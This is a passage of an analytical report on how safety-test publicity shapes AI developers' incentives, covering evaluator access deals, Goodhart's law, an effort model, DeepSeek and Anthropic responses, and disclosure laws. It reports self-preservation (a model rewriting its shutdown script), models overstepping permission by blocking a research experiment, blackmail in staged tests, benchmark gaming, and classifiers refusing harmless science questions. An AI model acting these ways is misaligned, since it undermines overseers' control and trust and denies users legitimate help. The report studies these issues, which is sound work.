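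The restriction on internal models is the most serious remaining one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Transluce can examine such a model but can't publish what it finds. The restriction could also bias the public record in the opposite direction from press coverage, because if OpenAI shelved a model for doing badly, those results would stay private. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so the findings can still influence the company.

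OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Bak-Coleman warns that in this kind of arrangement, an evaluator could soften a current report in the hope of future access. Transluce has reduced the risk by refusing payment and publishing the terms in advance. Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic may require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

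None of these agreements covers the kind of test that produced most of the headlines. Anyone can run 50 prompts through a public chatbot and publish a percentage without signing a contract or giving the developer a chance to reply. The remedies for those tests are for evaluators to disclose information about their methods and business, and for reporters to ask how many other tests produced less interesting numbers.

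## Incentives for AI developers

A developer whose model gets a bad safety headline can make the model safer, or it can raise the score without improving much else, which is often easier. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so training a more capable model can be enough to raise the score. Whether publicity improves safety therefore depends on how developers respond to it. Researchers had studied similar responses in other fields long before AI safety rankings existed.

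### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the law schools

If a high score on a safety benchmark brings good press, developers have a reason to train their models for that benchmark. HarmBench, for example, contains 400 public requests. A developer can train its model on those 400, and the score then stops predicting how the model will respond to other requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which now refers to any number becoming less informative when someone has a reason to push it up or down. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy.

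Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the same decade, describes a second harm. The more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In the HarmBench example, the developer might move staff from other safety work to those 400 requests. The score would then be misleading, and the model could be less safe than before.

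The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder documented both effects in American law schools, which U.S. News ranks every year. Their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on interviews with deans, other staff and students. Some schools shifted spending to scholarships for applicants with high test scores and to glossy brochures for the academics who vote in the ranking's reputation survey. Others mainly changed their numbers by moving students with low scores into part-time programmes that the ranking did not count at the time, or by briefly hiring their own graduates, who then counted as employed.

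U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Schools looked for other ways to improve their numbers. "It's a continual game," Sauder said in an interview carried by GSRA (2016).

A single safety benchmark has less power over AI developers than the dominant law school ranking has over law schools. One publisher dominates law school rankings, while dozens of safety benchmarks give conflicting results. But developers can react much faster, because they can put a filter in front of a model in days, whereas a law school has to wait for next year's applicants.

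### Effort on the publicised test and on other safety work

Economists have a simple model of this problem, set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The paper begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In the model, rewarding one task affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

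In a stripped-down version for AI, a developer chooses how much effort to put into a publicised safety test (e1) and into all its other safety work (e2). The effort costs

cost = (e1² + e2²)/2 + g × e1 × e2

The squares make each extra unit of effort more expensive than the last. The number g describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If they compete for the same researchers and computers, g is positive, because more of one makes the other more expensive. Each unit of either kind is worth v to the developer for private reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, and each unit of e1 also brings publicity worth b. The developer maximises

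v × (e1 + e2) + b × e1 − cost

When g is between −1 and 1 and neither effort is negative, the solution is

e1 = (v + b − gv) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (v − g(v + b)) / (1 − g²)

With v = 1, this gives:

| Relation between the two kinds of work | Publicity reward b | Effort on the test (e1) | Other safety work (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
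| They compete (g = 0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the two kinds of work compete, raising the publicity reward from 0 to 0.5 doubles the effort on the test and halves the effort on other work. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so publicity can still be worthwhile. The developer drops g units of other work for each unit of effort that publicity adds to the test. With g at 0.5, the public is worse off only if a unit of other work protects people more than twice as much as a unit of work on the test.

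The result reverses when g is below zero. This can happen when a tool that a developer builds to catch cheating on a benchmark also catches cheating elsewhere. Publicity for the benchmark then increases both kinds of work.

The model overstates the benefits of publicity in one respect, because it treats all effort on the test as real safety work. A developer that trains its AI system to refuse the published prompts increases e1, but this may not protect anyone.

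Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer has less reason to reward one task when the competing tasks are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. Nobody sets the publicity reward for AI safety, so that remedy isn't available. Evaluators can instead measure more of the other work, for example by changing the subject of their tests without notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give general safety research its own staff and budget, which would bring g closer to zero.

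### A simulation with users, funders and the press

The two-task model leaves out the people who create the publicity reward. Dave and colleagues included them in a computer simulation they published in October 2026. The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of users, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. The developers, the regulator and the funders follow fixed rules in some runs, and language models play them in others.

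After each round of scores, the outlet reports any critical incident and chooses up to six other stories. Coverage has no effect on how satisfied users are, but it does affect how many of them look for another product. For a developer with negative coverage, that share is

0.05 + attention × |sentiment| × trust in leaderboards

Suppose media attention is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sentiment is −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Then 22 percent of the users who trust leaderboards most (trust of 0.85) will look for another provider, as will 10 percent of the most sceptical companies (trust of 0.25). Negative sentiment can also halve the rating that venture capital and corporate funders use to divide up their money.

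When the coverage reaches a crisis, developers that follow the fixed rules move four percentage points of their budget from research and development to safety. The researchers wrote that response into the rules, so it isn't evidence that real developers behave this way. The rules also leave out the response that worried Campbell, because developers can't change which benchmarks they focus on.

The main experiment tested how hiding test items affected the gap between each benchmark's published scores and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it matched best. When language models played the developers, hiding all the items narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit for reasoning. The developers had invested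 heavily in reasoning, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors.

The result was inconclusive for adversarial robustness, the benchmark most like a jailbreak test. Hiding the items narrowed the gap slightly when language models played the developers, but widened it slightly under the fixed rules.

The researchers set by hand what each hidden test rewards, and they present the results as hypotheses. When they started the fixed-rule runs with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened. The simulation gives a reason to doubt that secrecy alone makes a score more useful, but given these limits, it doesn't show that Gray Swan is wrong to keep its test items private.

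Dave and colleagues also outline the most relevant experiment, which would shift the outlet's attention from leaderboard changes to safety incidents, or the other way round, and test whether developers' investment followed. They have not run it, so the remaining evidence is the record of what real companies did.

### DeepSeek's safety tests after the R1 headlines

In September 2025, almost eight months after Cisco published R1's 100 percent failure score, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on the model in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In it, DeepSeek admits that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as "moderate", comparable with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That rating is closer to Cisco's result than it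 sounds, because Cisco had jailbroken GPT-4o on 86 percent of requests.

The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains a safety report with six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own tests, and sections on other languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek gives R1's results with and without the filter that protects its official service. DeepSeek calls the model's safety "superior" with the filter, but people who download R1 don't get the filter. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the Nature article, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all of it is static, while real attackers adapt.

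The timing fits a response to the headlines, but peer review explains it at least as well. Referees asked the company, among other things, whether R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They could also have asked about safety.

DeepSeek had published safety tests, but in 2026 FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were brittle. DeepSeek then commissioned an outside evaluation of the model's August version from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to review, revise or veto the findings.

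Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since the April version. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. The report does not explain why the model improved, so press attention is only one possible reason.

### Whether Anthropic's fix for blackmail generalised

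Anthropic's changes to Claude are better documented. While assessing Claude 4 during training, the company itself found the blackmail problem, and it also found that the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks and to harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy it. Because Anthropic knew about the blackmail problem before any reporter did, the headlines can at most have affected how urgently it worked on it.

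Anthropic's first remedy was to train models on examples of good behaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test, which was close to teaching to the test. With enough carefully written examples, the misconduct rate on its staged tests fell to about 1 percent, but a broader set of automated audits showed no such improvement. The company called this kind of training risky because it removes the symptom that testers look for and leaves most of the underlying problem. It still considers direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak. Among released models, only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on these scenarios.

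Anthropic then looked for the cause and found that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test put the model in charge of a company's email. Adding software tools to the training exercises substantially reduced misconduct, even though the model did not need them. In another experiment, the company trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

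This broader training improved both the publicised score and other conduct, so g is negative for it in the two-task model. The training on test-like scenarios mostly increased e1.

Newer staged tests give mixed evidence on how far the improvement extends. In the scenario where an AI research assistant objects to an experiment, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did so in two. Both models belong to generations with a perfect score on the blackmail test, and both told the team what they had done. Outside the Gemini family, each model remarked that it might be in a test in at most two of its 20 runs, so recognition of the test is a weaker explanation here than for the blackmail score. But the study did not include Claude Opus 4 as a baseline, so it doesn't show that the new training caused the newer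 models' openness.

Anthropic got credit for its perfect score on the blackmail evaluation. It had claimed only that its newer models never resort to blackmail in that evaluation, but The Next Web (2026) reported the company as saying that it had eliminated the behaviour from its production models. If reporters treat a perfect score on one test as proof that a behaviour is gone, developers get more good publicity for fixing their models' behaviour on that test than the fix deserves.

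### Safeguards that block harmless requests

Developers can also reduce their jailbreak scores by blocking more requests of every kind. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate programs that screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. API customers got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

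The classifiers flagged many ordinary exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives two results from the testing company Vals AI for a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 could answer the flagged questions, the combined system scored 93.18 percent and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56 percent and came 94th. The difference of nearly 38 points means the classifiers flagged at least that share of the questions.

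A jailbreak benchmark doesn't measure how many harmless requests a filter blocks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 science requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 99 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A test made up only of harmful requests would still give the filter a score of 99 percent, and would rank it above another developer's filter that blocked fewer harmless requests but caught 97 percent of the harmful ones.

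Anthropic had these safeguards in place at launch, three days before the government's order on Fable, so the order cannot explain them. But the order showed developers that one narrow jailbreak can take a product offline for 18 days, and they face no comparable penalty for blocking a chemistry student's homework question.

The safeguards also made outside testing harder. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the switch appeared in a separate log instead of the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. As a result, the public got no score. Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so a published result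 may soon be out of date.

### What system cards leave out

Developers decide which results of their own tests to publish. Meta said it had tested whether its Llama 4 models could help with biological and cyber attacks, but did not publish the results. Other companies published results without explaining how they interpreted them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say which test result would have changed its conclusion. For one group of hacking exercises, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than an older model.

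A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring, so a developer has little commercial reason to try hard for a high one. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The first figure may not have been meant to mislead, since counting one attempt is common practice. But a reader who saw only that figure would have thought the model much less capable.

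Developers can improve a score by choosing among results, without changing their models. Dave and colleagues report that before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. If 27 variants are equally good and only luck separates their scores, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average. Chatbot Arena ranks general quality, but a developer could do the same with safety tests. Depending on which scorer it chose from Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, a company could have reported the same answers as 97 percent unsafe or 12 percent unsafe.

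Companies sometimes omit test results that may have helped them. Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 on its staged scenarios because the model often recognised that it was being tested, although the results would probably have made the model look good. Outsiders rarely learn which tests a company ran and left out, so they can't tell how often omissions help or hurt the company.

### Whether candid developers get worse headlines

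When one company publishes its model's faults and a competitor doesn't, reporters have more to write about the first company. Over time, both might learn to publish less. For this to happen, disclosing faults has to bring worse coverage than withholding them, and that coverage has to affect what developers disclose.

Coverage of the Concordia evaluation offers some support for a penalty. V4 Pro rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Concordia advised caution with such results because the model often recognised this type of test. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, put the 40 percent in the headline and noted there that DeepSeek had commissioned the audit. The headline did not mention that the guardrails were off, which appeared in the line below.

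Other outlets were milder. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) described the safeguards as fragile, but its summary mentioned the progress since the previous version. According to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026), the South China Morning Post's headline called DeepSeek "China's latest developer to worry about losing control of AI", which makes the company sound responsible.

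DeepSeek's Nature article had a similar reception. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) led with the risks, then credited the company with a significant move towards transparency. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said approvingly that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Newsgd repeated a comment by Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who called the publication "a very welcome precedent". Both men had reviewed the paper, and they praised its openness in general more than its safety section.

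Silence did not protect DeepSeek either. Its worst headlines came in early 2025, from other companies' tests, before it had published its safety report. Later outside tests also produced unflattering stories, even when the results were better. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) opens by reporting that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. For a developer that cares only about its reputation, disclosure is the better choice if

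cost of its own bad headline < chance that outsiders find the fault × cost of their headline

If exposure by outsiders would do three times as much damage as disclosure, a developer is better off disclosing whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Outsiders are likely to expose jailbreaks of a public model, since Cisco's whole assessment of R1 cost less than $50. They are much less likely to expose a fault in a model that only the company's staff can use. Any penalty for candour is therefore most likely to suppress findings about internal models.

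Economic theory also gives a reason, called unravelling, why developers might not benefit from withholding test results. Suppose three developers know that their models fail 10, 50 and 90 percent of a test, and buyers know that each has run it. If all three keep quiet, buyers will assume the average, 50 percent, so the first developer gains by publishing its 10 percent. Buyers will then assume 70 percent for the other two, so the second gains by publishing its 50 percent. Buyers can then work out the third developer's score even if it stays silent.

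Developers have an incentive to publish safety results only if buyers treat a lack of results as a bad sign. A reader who sees "model fails 50 percent of safety tests" and nothing about a competitor that published no results may conclude that the competitor is safer. In that case, the developer that published would have done better to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute's index marks companies down for disclosing little, but a news story about one score usually doesn't mention which developers published nothing.

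There is even less evidence that developers respond by disclosing less. No developer is known to have said publicly that bad headlines led it to publish less about safety. DeepSeek disclosed more after the R1 coverage. Anthropic kept publishing staged tests after the blackmail stories, and one of its employees co-wrote the 2026 study in which Claude models overrode their instructions. Anthropic had also softened the comparison from the start by publishing competitors' blackmail rates beside its own, in a chart that Willison reproduced. The high rate it reported for Opus 4 later made the perfect score newsworthy, so its candour may eventually have helped its reputation.

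Evidence from two companies can't settle whether bad headlines lead developers to stop publishing a test, especially since a developer that did so quietly would leave no document explaining why. A better study would list the tests in each company's successive system cards and check whether those that had produced bad headlines were more likely to disappear than the others. It would also need to count separately the tests a company dropped because every model now passes them.

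### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators can make some disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and how outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, from the same year, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. If every large developer has to publish, a candid developer stands out less, and journalists can compare companies instead of writing about the only one that published.

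Comparisons between companies will be poor if each company chooses its own tests. SB 53 lets developers decide which prompts and scorers to use and how to summarise the results. It covers only very large harms, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a company could comply fully and still leave out an embarrassing result on bias. Dave and colleagues suggest using their simulation to test whether disclosure laws change how developers invest or only how they present themselves, but have not done so.

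Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request. Since the documents don't have to be public, a developer can report a fault to the regulator without attracting press coverage. But the public then has to trust the regulator to ask for the documents and act on them.
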